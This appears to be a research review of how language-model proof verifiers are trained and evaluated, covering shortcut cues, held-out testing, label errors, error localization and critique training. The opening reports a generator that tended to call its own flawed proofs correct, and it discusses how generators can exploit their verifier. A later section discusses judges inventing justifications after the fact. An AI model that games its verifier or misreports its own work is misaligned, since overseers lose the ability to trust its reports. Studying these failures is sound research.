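Training against a proof judge can still produce good proofs. The generator that Shao and colleagues trained this way did well when mathematicians graded its competition proofs, so it can't have learned mainly to exploit its verifier. But when the researchers asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier did not. They then began rewarding the generator for accurate self-assessment too.

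A slow judge holds up training, so *QED-Nano* used the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS-20B as its judge and gave it a marking scheme for each problem. A small, fast judge makes long training practical, but long training also gives the generator more chances to find the judge's mistakes.

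## What does accuracy on held-out solutions show?

High accuracy on held-out solutions, which the verifier never saw in training, shows that it hasn't merely memorized its training examples, but not which rule it follows. A surface cue that predicts correctness in the training data usually predicts it equally well in a random sample from the same source. In the invented example, judging by polish would be just as accurate on new solutions with the same proportions. A held-out set exposes a shortcut only if it includes solutions for which the cue points to the wrong verdict.

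Mahdavi and colleagues found that the human labels in the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of model-written proofs, can often be predicted without checking the mathematics. They wrote a rule that labels a proof "incorrect" if the problem contains the word "triangle". It labels any other proof "correct" if the proof contains three dashes in a row, and "incorrect" if it doesn't. The rule was right on 65.1% of the 292 test proofs, compared with 61.4% for GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. A small classifier given only a numerical summary of each text reached 75.3%, compared with 70.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, also from 2025. The rule works because language models often got geometry wrong, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than the others, used dashes to separate sections.

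The rule itself may add little. Yang and colleagues, who used the same test set, counted 185 invalid proofs, so rejecting every proof would score 63.4%. Mahdavi and colleagues list a baseline of 53.2%. The classifier scores well above both figures.

### What researchers can hold out

| Held out | Shortcuts it can reveal | Cues that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions | Memorizing particular solutions | Familiar problems and answers |
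| Problems | Memorizing answers or how hard a problem is | Topics and generators' habits |
| Generators | Recognizing one model's habits | Topics and difficulty |
| Writing styles | Relying on layout or wording | The structure of the argument |
| Whole benchmarks | Anything peculiar to one dataset | Cues that both datasets share |

*AdvancedMathBench* tested its verifier on 94 proofs kept out of training. The verifier scored a Balanced F1 of 82.1%, compared with 70.6% for GPT-5.5. This test was fairly weak because the verifier was also trained on proofs of the benchmark's own problems, and had probably seen other proofs of some of the problems in the test.

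*AutoPyVerifier* (2026) learns sets of small Python checks from GPT-4.1's outputs, then tests them unchanged on outputs from a held-out generator, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The learned sets often still beat the initial ones, by up to 54.4 points of F1, but some did no better or slightly worse. Because the checks are programs rather than trained models, the result is more useful as an example of testing on a held-out generator than as evidence of how trained verifiers will behave.

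Researchers can also balance the test set so that a cue carries no information, as Mahdavi and colleagues did with the right and wrong answers to their numerical problems. A verifier that judged only by topic or difficulty would then do no better than chance. Balancing by problem doesn't remove cues that differ between solutions to the same problem, such as a hesitant tone.

### ProofVerifier's tests

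Yang and colleagues' own test set has 238 proofs of 51 questions, none of which appear in the training data. The problem sources, prompting methods and generators are the same as in training, so patterns typical of those generators' proofs could still help the verifier. Two people labeled each proof. The set also includes proofs on which the models that labeled the training data disagreed, which probably makes it harder than the training set.

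They also tested on the Open Proof Corpus and on ProofBench, the 435 proofs that Ma and colleagues collected. The starting models were versions of Qwen3 trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1's May 2025 release. Accuracy before and after training was:

| Model size | Own test set | Open Proof Corpus | ProofBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 71.6% → 76.8% | 70.8% → 75.7% | 59.3% → 67.5% |
| 14 billion | 71.9% → 79.0% | 69.4% → 77.4% | 59.8% → 68.5% |
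| 32 billion | 72.5% → 82.4% | 70.2% → 81.3% | 56.9% → 69.4% |

GPT-5-mini from August 2025 scored 74.6% on Yang and colleagues' own set of 238 proofs. A verifier that accepted every proof would score 59.2%, because 141 of the 238 are valid.

Yang and colleagues sorted the 97 flawed proofs by type of error and counted how many the 8-billion-parameter model rejected:

| Type of error | Proofs | Rejected before training | Rejected after training |
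|---|---|---|---|
| Unjustified assumptions | 15 | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| Incomplete logic | 55 | 42.7% | 56.8% |
| Invented conclusions | 27 | 41.3% | 55.6% |

These figures put the TNR at about 44% before training and 57% after. The overall accuracy then implies a TPR of about 90% both times. Training mostly made Mahdavi and colleagues' verifier stricter, but it helped this model reject more flawed proofs without rejecting more valid ones. Even so, the model still accepted about 43% of the flawed proofs, which its accuracy of 76.8% doesn't show.

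The clearest sign of overfitting comes from another verifier, OPC-R1-8B, which was built from the same 8-billion-parameter model and trained on about 3,000 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus. It scored 82.0% on that corpus's test set but 64.6% on Yang and colleagues' set, 7 points below the model it started from. It may have learned shortcuts that work only on the corpus, or a different standard of validity. It may also have been unprepared for some kinds of proof in the other set, such as reference proofs in which a model had filled in missing steps. Moving to a new benchmark changes all of these at once, so we can't tell from the drop which one mattered.

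ProofVerifier's accuracy fell far less when it moved in the other direction. Yang and colleagues left geometry problems out of its training data, so it is very unlikely to have learned the "triangle" rule. Its smallest version scored 75.7% on the corpus, compared with 75.3% for Mahdavi and colleagues' classifier, although the classifier presumably learned from the corpus's training proofs.

For the style test, Gemini 3 Pro rewrote the proofs in Yang and colleagues' set in three other styles while trying to keep their logical structure. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy was:

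| | Original | Mathematics forum | Textbook | Research article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6% | 56.7% | 65.2% | 65.0% |
| After training | 76.8% | 58.2% | 68.5% | 67.5% |
| Gain in points | 5.2 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

The trained verifier lost between 8 and 19 points when the style changed, and on forum-style proofs it did no better than accepting every proof would, assuming the share of valid proofs stayed the same. Yang and colleagues call it robust because training helped in every style, which is generous given these losses. The untrained model lost almost as much, so most of the drop can't come from shortcuts learned in this training. Some of the drop may not be verifier error, because forum posts skip steps, and if the rewriting removed a step that a proof needed, a verifier would be right to reject the proof.

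### Sampling error

If a verifier has accuracy p on n independent proofs, the standard error is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With 238 proofs, the standard error is about 2.7 percentage points at an accuracy of 76.8% and 2.5 points at 82.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the smallest ProofVerifier, which scored 76.8%, therefore runs from about 71% to 82%. Yang and colleagues averaged eight runs per proof, which reduces the noise from the verifier's randomness but not from the choice of proofs.

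The proofs also aren't independent, because each question has 4.7 of them on average and a verifier that misinterprets a question may misjudge all of them. With m proofs per question and a correlation ρ between verdicts on the same question, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). A correlation of 0.2, which is only a guess, would raise it from 2.7 points to 3.6.

Comparing two models on the same proofs is more precise, because only the proofs that exactly one of them judges correctly affect the difference. If those make up a fifth of the proofs, the standard error of the difference is about 2.9 points, ignoring that some proofs share a question. The smallest model's gain of 5.2 points is less than two standard errors, and the largest model's gain of 9.9 is more than three. Accuracy rose in all nine comparisons across three benchmarks, so the improvement is very unlikely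 to be chance. The individual gains in the style test are too small to interpret, and the gain of 8.4 points on unjustified assumptions amounts to about one proof in 15.

### Errors in the labels

Test labels can be wrong too. If a share e of them is wrong, and the wrong ones are unrelated to the verifier's mistakes, a verifier with true accuracy a will have a measured accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

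Mahdavi and colleagues cite an estimate that human labelers were right 90.4% of the time on the Open Proof Corpus. If so, a perfect verifier would score 90.4% against their labels, a 95% accurate verifier would score 86.4%, and a 90% accurate one would score 82.3%. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025, scored 87.7% with a majority vote of eight judgments, so the test set can hardly distinguish it from a better verifier. A verifier's score can also be too high if it overlooks the same subtle gaps as the labelers.

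Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, checked such disagreements by hand. Their method examines a proof as a whole and then in smaller and smaller pieces, and rejects it if any check finds a serious error. They reviewed 70 cases in which it rejected a proof that human graders had given full marks:

| Model | Real, critical error | Minor error | Unfounded objection |
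|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

In 27 of their 50 supposed false rejections, the three stronger models, all from 2025, had identified critical errors that the graders missed. Most of the weakest model's objections were unfounded. Label errors therefore lower the better verifiers' scores most and make the gap between strong and weak verifiers look smaller than it is. However, the samples are small, and Huang and colleagues reviewed only rejections. Correcting just those labels would favor strict verifiers, because nobody checked for mistakes among the labels that agreed with them.

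Disagreeing with the labels doesn't always mean a verifier is better. In *AdvancedMathBench*, where annotators with PhD-level training examined each full proof, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs in the cases analyzed. The benchmark's developers judged it too strict in 94 of them, often because it treated a conventional omission or a choice of notation as a real error.

Automatic labels can be wrong in a more systematic way. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 audit their Lean-based labels without showing it the labels. In one class of supposed errors, where the formal proof had applied an equation in the wrong direction, it judged 28 of 30 to be sound. That class made up only 2.7% of the incorrect proofs before filtering. But if the same process produces such labels in both the training and test sets, a verifier scores higher by learning to repeat the mistakes.

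*Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) offers a good model for checking a verifier against people. It fixes the verifier's prompts, outputs and voting rule before anyone looks at a human label. One annotator then labels 600 solutions without knowing which model wrote them or what the verifier decided, and another independently labels 180 of them. Reporting how often the two annotators agree, alongside how often the verifier agrees with them, helps readers judge how high a score is realistic.

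### Accurate averages and inaccurate grades

A grader can rank models well while still misgrading individual proofs. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built ProofAutoGrader by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro each problem and proof along with a reference solution and grading guidelines. They used it to grade 14 systems from 2025 on 30 basic and 30 advanced olympiad-style problems. Its average grade for each system correlated with the human average at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Across 170 of their internal systems, the correlation was 0.87. On individual solutions, however, the grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors or marked down correct solutions that took an unusual approach.

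Averaging explains how both can be true. On the basic problems, the systems' human averages ranged from 12% to 89%, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points on the 7-point scale. Suppose a grader's errors on single proofs are independent, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Over 30 problems, the error in the average shrinks to 2/√30, or about 0.37 points, and the correlation between averages is

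1.6 / √(1.6² + 0.37²) ≈ 0.97

Giving every proof one point too many would not lower a grader's correlation. High correlations like these therefore support using the grader to compare models, but not to decide whether a particular proof is valid.

Luong and colleagues also had models sort 1,000 individual proofs into four grades, with about the same number of proofs in each. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o3, was right 54.0% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. The models had no reference solution or grading guidelines, so averaging isn't the only reason for the difference.

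In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested single proofs with those materials. They made 48 solutions by taking reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserting errors that should lower the score by a chosen number of points. The flawed solutions started out as correct, well-written ones, so a polished appearance is a poor guide to the grade.

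They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / 49

Here Oᵢⱼ is how often one grader gives i points and the other gives j, and Eᵢⱼ is how often that would happen by chance. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A disagreement of four points counts 16 times as much as a disagreement of one.

Two human experts reached 0.76. No model reached 0.70 with the reference solution and marking scheme, or exceeded 0.53 without them. With ProofAutoGrader's prompt and a majority vote of 16, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 0.55, Gemini 3 Pro 0.44, Qwen3.5-27B 0.38 and Kimi K2.5 0.26. The last three also overgraded by about 1.5 to 2.3 points on average. Polished writing may have misled them, but a model that simply failed to find the errors would overgrade too. The test had only 48 solutions to six problems, so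 small differences between models are weak evidence that one grades better than another.

Part of the shortfall comes from the prompting. Ospanov and colleagues had a model argue for each possible grade and then repeatedly judge which argument was fairest. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's score to 0.63, from 0.45 with a standard prompt and majority vote. Fine-tuning gave a less convincing gain. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on model-generated flawed proofs and tested it on proofs generated the same way. Its agreement rose from 0.02 to 0.35 when it had the reference solution and marking scheme, but only from 0.06 to 0.07 without them.

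### Do smaller models suffice?

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models on three sets of olympiad proofs. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models were also up to 25 percentage points less likely to give the same verdict three times in a row. They accepted flawed proofs 13.3 points more often on average than the larger models, but rejected valid proofs only 1.1 points more often.

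The choice of prompt could matter more than the choice of model. A strict step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by as much as 27.3 points, because it led the model to reject many valid proofs. Naik and colleagues combined 12 calls to a model across eight prompts and accepted a proof if at least eight of the calls accepted it. On ProofBench, this raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%, matching or beating the larger models. They had tuned the prompts on another benchmark's proofs with a different model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gain carried over to a new model and a new dataset.

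They conclude that verifying proofs doesn't require a frontier model. The evidence is good for these benchmarks, but Huang and colleagues found that strong models lose marks on one of the three for noticing real errors, so the true gap between strong and weaker models may be wider than the measured one.

Newer and larger models aren't uniformly better either. On the 888 proofs in *AdvancedMathBench*, from July 2026, scores for the verdict alone were:

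| Model | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4% |

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote better proofs than DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the benchmark's undergraduate problems, but it accepted more than twice as many flawed proofs. These scores don't show whether a model that rejected a proof had found the actual error.

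### When valid proofs are rare

Even an accurate verifier can be unreliable on hard problems, because few of the proofs it judges there are valid. Mahdavi and colleagues collected 48 proofs that GPT-OSS-120B wrote for the two hardest problems they tried from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 contained critical errors. GPT-5 accepted seven, so its accuracy was about 85% even though every proof it accepted was wrong.

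Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of valid proofs and rejects 85% of invalid ones. If half the proofs are valid, 86% of those it accepts will be valid. If only one in 50 is valid, the figure drops to 11%, although the verifier hasn't changed. A test set with plenty of valid proofs is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust an acceptance on a problem that generators rarely solve, and training a generator against the verifier can change the mix of proofs again. Mahdavi and colleagues tried giving GPT-5 a reference solution and, separately, taking a majority vote over five judgments, but neither was enough to fix its mistakes. The vote should have removed many of them if they were mostly random.

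## Does a correct verdict mean that the verifier found the error?

A verifier can correctly reject a flawed proof even if it flagged only something harmless. Researchers check whether it found the real flaw by having it name the error and comparing its critique with an expert's.

One of the flawed proofs in *AdvancedMathBench* tries to show that, among all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. Two of its steps matter here:

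- Step 5 argues that a shortest curve must have the same curvature everywhere.
- Step 9 notes that such a curve is a circle and concludes that the circle is the shortest.

The expert who reviewed the proof marked step 9 as a fatal error. The proof shows that if a shortest curve exists, it is a circle, but never shows that one exists. The same reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest whole number. Since N² is larger than N for every N above 1, a largest whole number, if there is one, must be 1. Step 5 also contains a slip, which the writer could fix by changing a sign. It defines a perpendicular arrow that points to the right of the curve, then uses a formula meant for one that points to the left.

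Suppose two verifiers reject the proof with these (invented) critiques:

- "Step 9 treats the circle as the minimum without showing that a minimum exists."
- "Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions for the perpendicular arrow."

Both verdicts are right, but only the critique of step 9 explains why the proof fails. A verifier that rejects proofs over sign conventions would also reject a version that fixed step 9 but kept the slip in step 5.

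### How VerifierBench scores reasons

VerifierBench, the part of *AdvancedMathBench* that tests verifiers, contains 888 model-written proofs. Its developers favored plausible proofs on which repeated automatic checks disagreed, so these proofs are probably harder to judge than a random sample. Experts read each proof to the end because the first mistake is often a minor slip. They recorded the first fatal error, which breaks the whole argument, and any recoverable errors before it, which a small correction would fix. They also explained what was wrong.

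The model being tested sees the problem and the proof, but not the expert's analysis. A meta-verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, then compares the model's critique with that analysis. A criticism counts as a match only if it concerns the same step, gives essentially the same reason and has support in the text of the proof. For a proof with a fatal error, the credit is roughly as follows:

| Verdict and critique | Credit |
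|---|---|
| Rejects the proof, names every relevant error and makes no serious false objection | 1 |
| Rejects the proof and names the fatal error, but misses a recoverable one or adds a few minor false objections | 0.75 |
| Rejects the proof, but misses the fatal error or makes serious false objections | 0.5 |
| Accepts the proof | 0 |

The meta-verifier agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time. Its task is fairly easy because it compares two written analyses and doesn't have to check the mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that judging a critique is much harder without a human critique to compare it with. On 49 critiques of ordinary chatbot responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 73% correctly on its own and 92% when it compared their main points with those of a human critique. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 49% and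 86%.

VerifierBench treats the expert's analysis as the truth, so a model that finds a real error the expert missed can lose credit. The experts could also see other models' assessments while they worked. They were told not to trust these by default, but the assessments may still have drawn their attention to the errors that models tend to notice.

### What happens to the scores

Across the 11 models and settings tested, scoring the reasons as well as the verdicts lowered the average TNR by 12.3 percentage points and the average Balanced F1 by 9.0. The TPR barely changed, because a model that accepts a valid proof has no error to name. The test therefore can't show whether a model that accepted a valid proof had checked it.

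In the table below, the average credit for each right rejection is the TNR with reasons divided by the TNR for verdicts alone.

| Model | TNR, verdict only | TNR with reasons | Credit per right rejection | Balanced F1 with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 73.3% | 55.1% | 0.75 | 64.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 0.79 | 65.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 39.1% | 0.80 | 55.2% |
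| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.7% | 32.0% | 0.83 | 47.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 0.92 | 51.0% |

GPT-5.5's TNR fell by 18.2 points, but partial credit obscures how often it rejected flawed proofs for bad reasons. A poor critique gets half credit, and a critique that finds the fatal error but misses something minor gets three-quarters. If poor critiques caused the whole loss, they accompanied about half of GPT-5.5's correct rejections, but if minor omissions caused nearly all of it, the model found the fatal error in almost all of them. Under a stricter rule that gave no credit for poor critiques and full credit for the rest, its TNR could be anywhere from about 37% to 73%.

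Claude Opus 4.8 rejected far fewer flawed proofs, but its reasons usually matched the experts'. At most about 15% of its correct rejections came with poor critiques. It may have rejected only the proofs with the most obvious errors, which are also the easiest to explain.

The scoring may be too strict for some of the accepted proofs. VerifierBench counts a proof as correct only if the expert marked no errors, so a model gets no credit for accepting a sound argument with one notation slip.

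The results don't cover newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes one case in which both models missed a mistake during 12 rounds of review. They were reviewing a draft paper proving the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years. Human reviewers missed the mistake too. This is a single case, so it can't show how often the newest models overlook errors.

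### Which errors the models missed

VerifierBench classifies the errors in 112 flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted. The most common kind, with 51 cases, was an unjustified leap, a claim stated without the argument it needs, often with a word like "clearly". Another 15 were calculation mistakes, 14 were missing cases or other gaps, 11 were misreadings of the problem, and 11 were references to the wrong earlier step. Leaps were also the most common kind among the 251 flawed proofs that a weaker model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, accepted.

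A proof with a leap in it can still look finished, so a verifier that relied on appearance would miss the leap. But leaps may just be the most common flaw in these proofs. To show that they are harder to notice, we would also need to know how many of them the models caught. The wrong references matter less, because the mathematics in those steps can still be right.

A model can also avoid a kind of error in its own proofs and overlook it in others. A gap or a wrong reference was the main error in only 2 of GPT-5.5's 94 failed proofs, yet it accepted 25 proofs with these errors.

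The developers compared proving with verifying on 31 doctoral-level problems that appeared in both parts of the benchmark. Spearman's rank correlation between proof-writing scores and Balanced F1 with reasons was only 0.21, where 1 means that two rankings agree completely and 0 means that they are unrelated. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting wrote the best proofs but ranked eighth of 11 as a verifier, while GLM-5.2 ranked first as a verifier and seventh as a proof writer.

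The weak overall correlation of 0.21 combines two opposite trends. Proof-writing scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the TNR but −0.49 with the TPR, so models that wrote better proofs caught more errors but tended to reject more valid proofs. With so few models, the correlations of 0.21 and −0.49 could both be due to chance, while 0.78 probably isn't. Skill at writing proofs therefore seems to help a model notice errors, but not necessarily judge which of them matter.

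### Why a two-way verdict is easier to get right by luck

Wang and colleagues found that models solving problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, very rarely reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. Correct outcomes with flawed reasoning were much more common when models had to choose the better of two responses to a general request. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique with a correct choice in 26.1% of cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 33.6%, and RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a judge, in 44.2%. In one example, a judge correctly preferred one account of the French Revolution because it was better structured, while the human annotator preferred it because the other account contained historical errors.

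The number of possible outcomes explains part of the difference. Suppose a model reasons its way to the right outcome in a share s of cases and otherwise guesses among k equally likely outcomes. The share of its right outcomes that are lucky is then

(1 − s) / (1 − s + ks)

Suppose a model works out the right answer 60% of the time and guesses at random otherwise. If it is judging whether a solution is correct, it has two verdicts to choose from, and a quarter of its correct verdicts are lucky guesses. If it is solving AIME problems, which have 1,000 possible answers, fewer than one in a thousand of its correct answers are lucky guesses.

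Verifiers don't guess "correct" and "flawed" equally often, and one that rejects nearly every proof will be right about nearly all the flawed ones. It can usually give a reason for rejecting a proof, too, because most long proofs leave out a detail or contain an awkward line.

The number of possible outcomes can't explain everything, though. Olympiad problems with definite answers also have many possible answers, yet Guo and colleagues found that correct answers to them often came with flawed reasoning. MATH-500 is much easier, so the contrast between the two tasks reflects difficulty as well as the number of outcomes.

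The 26% to 44% figures also don't apply directly to proofs. Wang and colleagues counted a critique as flawed if its main points didn't match the human annotator's, but two people can have different good reasons for preferring the same response. They usually have less room to disagree about which step breaks a proof.

### Tests that score the location of the error

A simpler test is to have the verifier identify only the step that contains the first error. This is much harder to guess than the verdict. The solutions that Pandit and colleagues collected for Hard2Verify have 9.3 steps on average, so a random choice would be right about one time in nine.

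They measured location in two ways. They asked models directly for the first wrong step, and they also had models label every step and then took the first one labeled incorrect. The labels also gave a verdict on the whole solution, which counted as incorrect if any step did. Balanced F1 for four models from 2025 was:

| Model | Verdict on the whole solution | First error, from step labels | First error, asked directly |
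|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5% | 75.7% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5% | 62.8% | 52.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 83.3% | 57.8% | 45.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4% | 38.6% | 39.3% |

The first two columns of scores come from the same kind of step-by-step check, so they give the fairest comparison. GPT-5 scored 14 points lower when it had to locate the error correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 35 points lower. For three of the four models, labeling every step worked better than asking directly, perhaps because it made them examine each step more closely.

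A newer model, GPT-5.4, still had difficulty locating errors. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted a judgment as exact if it accepted a valid proof or named the first wrong step of an invalid one. GPT-5.4 was exact on 72.3% of 350 olympiad proofs and 75.0% of 200 university-level proofs. Adding Lean checks of individual inferences raised these figures to 81.4% and 84.5%.

A verifier that objects to nearly everything can appear good at detecting errors. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, took 450 solutions in which people had marked every step correct, and had a language model replace one middle step of each with a plausible but illogical version. They then asked judges to find the error:

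| Judge | Reported an error in altered solutions | Named the altered step | Reported an error in unaltered solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |

The judges also reported errors in 40% to 49% of the unaltered solutions, so some of their correct verdicts on the altered ones probably came from false objections. Some wrong locations were understandable, however, because the researchers left the later steps unchanged. A judge might reasonably have blamed the next step for not following from the altered one.

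The judges did better when they didn't have to search for the error. When Mittal and Arike pointed o4-mini to one step and showed it only the steps before it, it flagged 92.0% of the altered steps and only 10.4% of the originals. Nie and colleagues found a similar difference with GPT-OSS-120B on research-level proofs. The probability that the model scored a randomly chosen bad case worse than a randomly chosen good one was 0.68 when it judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged whether a specific proposed error was serious. The two tasks use different examples, and some proposed errors may be easy to dismiss, so the gap doesn't reflect only the difficulty of searching.

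### The right place for the wrong reason

A verifier can name the right step and still misunderstand what is wrong with it, which is a particular problem when the location is broad. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors later corrected. Their revision notes give locations such as "Lemma 4.1", so a verifier gets credit for any objection to that lemma, even a mistaken one.

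The benchmark is still hard. GPT-5.4 mini missed about 40% of the errors even when the researchers pooled its objections from eight runs. It also raised several objections per paper that matched none of the known errors. Some of these may have pointed to real errors that the authors hadn't mentioned, so the benchmark can't give an exact rate of false objections.

Barkallah and colleagues ran a stricter test on 16 AI-written proofs of research-level problems, in which expert referees had described 24 errors. A verifier must correctly identify where an error is and why it is an error, and GPT-5.5 judges whether its objection matches a referee's. Another copy of GPT-5.5, used as the verifier, found 54% of the errors in one ordinary reading. It found 66% when it first rewrote each proof as self-contained parts and checked them separately, and 71% after repeated checks. The increase from 54% to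 66% is only about three errors, so the test is too small to measure it precisely.

The evidence a judge has can affect how much it matters to score its reasons as well as its verdicts. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges notice that an answer relies on an outdated technical document. In a pilot where Gemini saw only the citation, it objected to all 24 faulty answers but gave the right reason for only 11. In the main test, where it could read both the old and the new document, it caught 43 of 48 faults, and the count was the same when a correct reason was required. Similarly, a verifier that can't follow a proof may suspect a problem without being able to identify it.

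The reason for a verdict also shows how serious an error is. Nie and colleagues' system found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions of all 11 still held after correction. A verdict of "incorrect" on each paper would have been defensible, but readers wouldn't have known from it whether to fix a detail or abandon the result.

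### Does the stated reason explain the verdict?

A verifier's critique can match an expert's even if the stated reason didn't produce the verdict. The verifier might decide to reject a proof because the problem looks hard, then search for an error to justify the decision. If it is good at mathematics, it may find the real error.

Studies of other tasks suggest that a verifier could reach a correct verdict without having found the error. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) changed the labels attached to summaries and found that language-model judges frequently made up justifications after the fact. The experiments covered only summaries and didn't include confidence intervals, so we can't use them to estimate how often proof verifiers do the same. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model can repeat a hint word for word in its reasoning and still base its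 answer on something else.

Researchers could test whether a verifier's verdict depends on the errors it reported by repairing those errors and leaving the rest of the proof unchanged. For the proof about circles, they would add an argument that a shortest curve exists and correct the sign in step 5. If the verifier still rejected the proof without reporting a new error, its original verdict probably depended on something else.

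Whether the verifier found the error before deciding to reject the proof may not matter to someone reading a single critique, since they can check the named error themselves. It matters more for predicting how the verifier will judge other proofs, because a verifier that looks for errors only after deciding to reject will miss them in any proof that looks correct at first.

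## Does learning from written critiques teach a verifier to check?

A written critique can correct a verifier that rejects a flawed solution for the wrong reason, which a binary label can't do. For example, a verifier might reject the flawed solution to (x + 3)(2 − x) = 4 by objecting to step 1, which is sound. If it must reproduce a critique explaining that step 2 is wrong because a product of 4 doesn't force either factor to be 4, that objection counts as an error.

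Researchers usually teach this by supervised fine-tuning, which minimizes

L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | problem, solution, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the t-th token of the critique. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, while a 300-token critique gives the model 300 predictions to get right. But perhaps only ten of those tokens identify the error. The model can reduce much of its loss by learning the usual layout and tone of a critique, and then write convincing ones without checking anything.

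### Early critique models

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, fine-tuned models on human-written critiques, mostly of short summaries. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. The researchers also found no clear sign that, as models grew, their ability to explain a flaw caught up with their ability to recognize a flawed answer. They concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques.

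Most mathematical verifiers of the time output only a score. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained verifiers on model-written rationales to write out a check before giving a score. Using these verifiers to choose among several solutions raised accuracy on grade-school problems from 73% to 93.4%. Later work added outcome-based reinforcement learning to this kind of imitation, according to *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025).

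### How Mirror-Critique works

Mirror-Critique, the method that Yang and colleagues present in *Critique to Verify*, combines the two. It gets its critiques cheaply by showing a small model the true solution:

1. The researchers train a generator with reinforcement learning and save the solutions it writes along the way.
2. They show Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general model, a problem, the true solution and one of the saved attempts. It writes a numbered analysis of the attempt and ends with "True" or "False", depending on whether the final answer is right.
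3. They keep the critique if this verdict is correct.
4. They fine-tune a base model to write the same critique without seeing the true solution. The 1.5-billion-parameter verifier learned from 170,000 examples and the 7-billion-parameter one from 116,000.
5. They continue with reinforcement learning that rewards only the verdict. They use equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to prevent collapse to a single verdict, and only problems that the generator solves less than 60% of the time.

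At test time, the generator writes 16 solutions and the verifier writes 16 critiques of each. If wᵢ is the share of critiques that accept solution i, each final answer receives

Σ (wᵢ + 0.15)

over the solutions that reach it, and the highest total wins. Suppose nine solutions reach one answer with scores of 0.1, and four reach another with scores of 0.8. The totals are 2.25 and 3.80, so the less common answer wins. If every solution had the same score, the result would be an ordinary majority vote.

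The table gives the percentage of right answers across five benchmarks:

| Method | 1.5B generator | 7B generator |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 49.2 | 57.3 |
| Majority vote of 16 | 55.7 | 61.8 |
| Skywork process reward model | 57.3 | 62.3 |
| Verifier trained on critiques alone | 55.5 | 62.2 |
| Same verifier after reinforcement learning | 58.2 | 63.0 |

Imitating critiques added almost nothing to a majority vote. A model that another team trained on 50,000 critiques from GPT-4o did no better, scoring 55.6 and 61.7. Reinforcement learning then added 2.7 points with the smaller generator and 0.8 with the larger. The benchmarks contain about 1,500 problems, so the 0.8-point gain amounts to about 12 problems.

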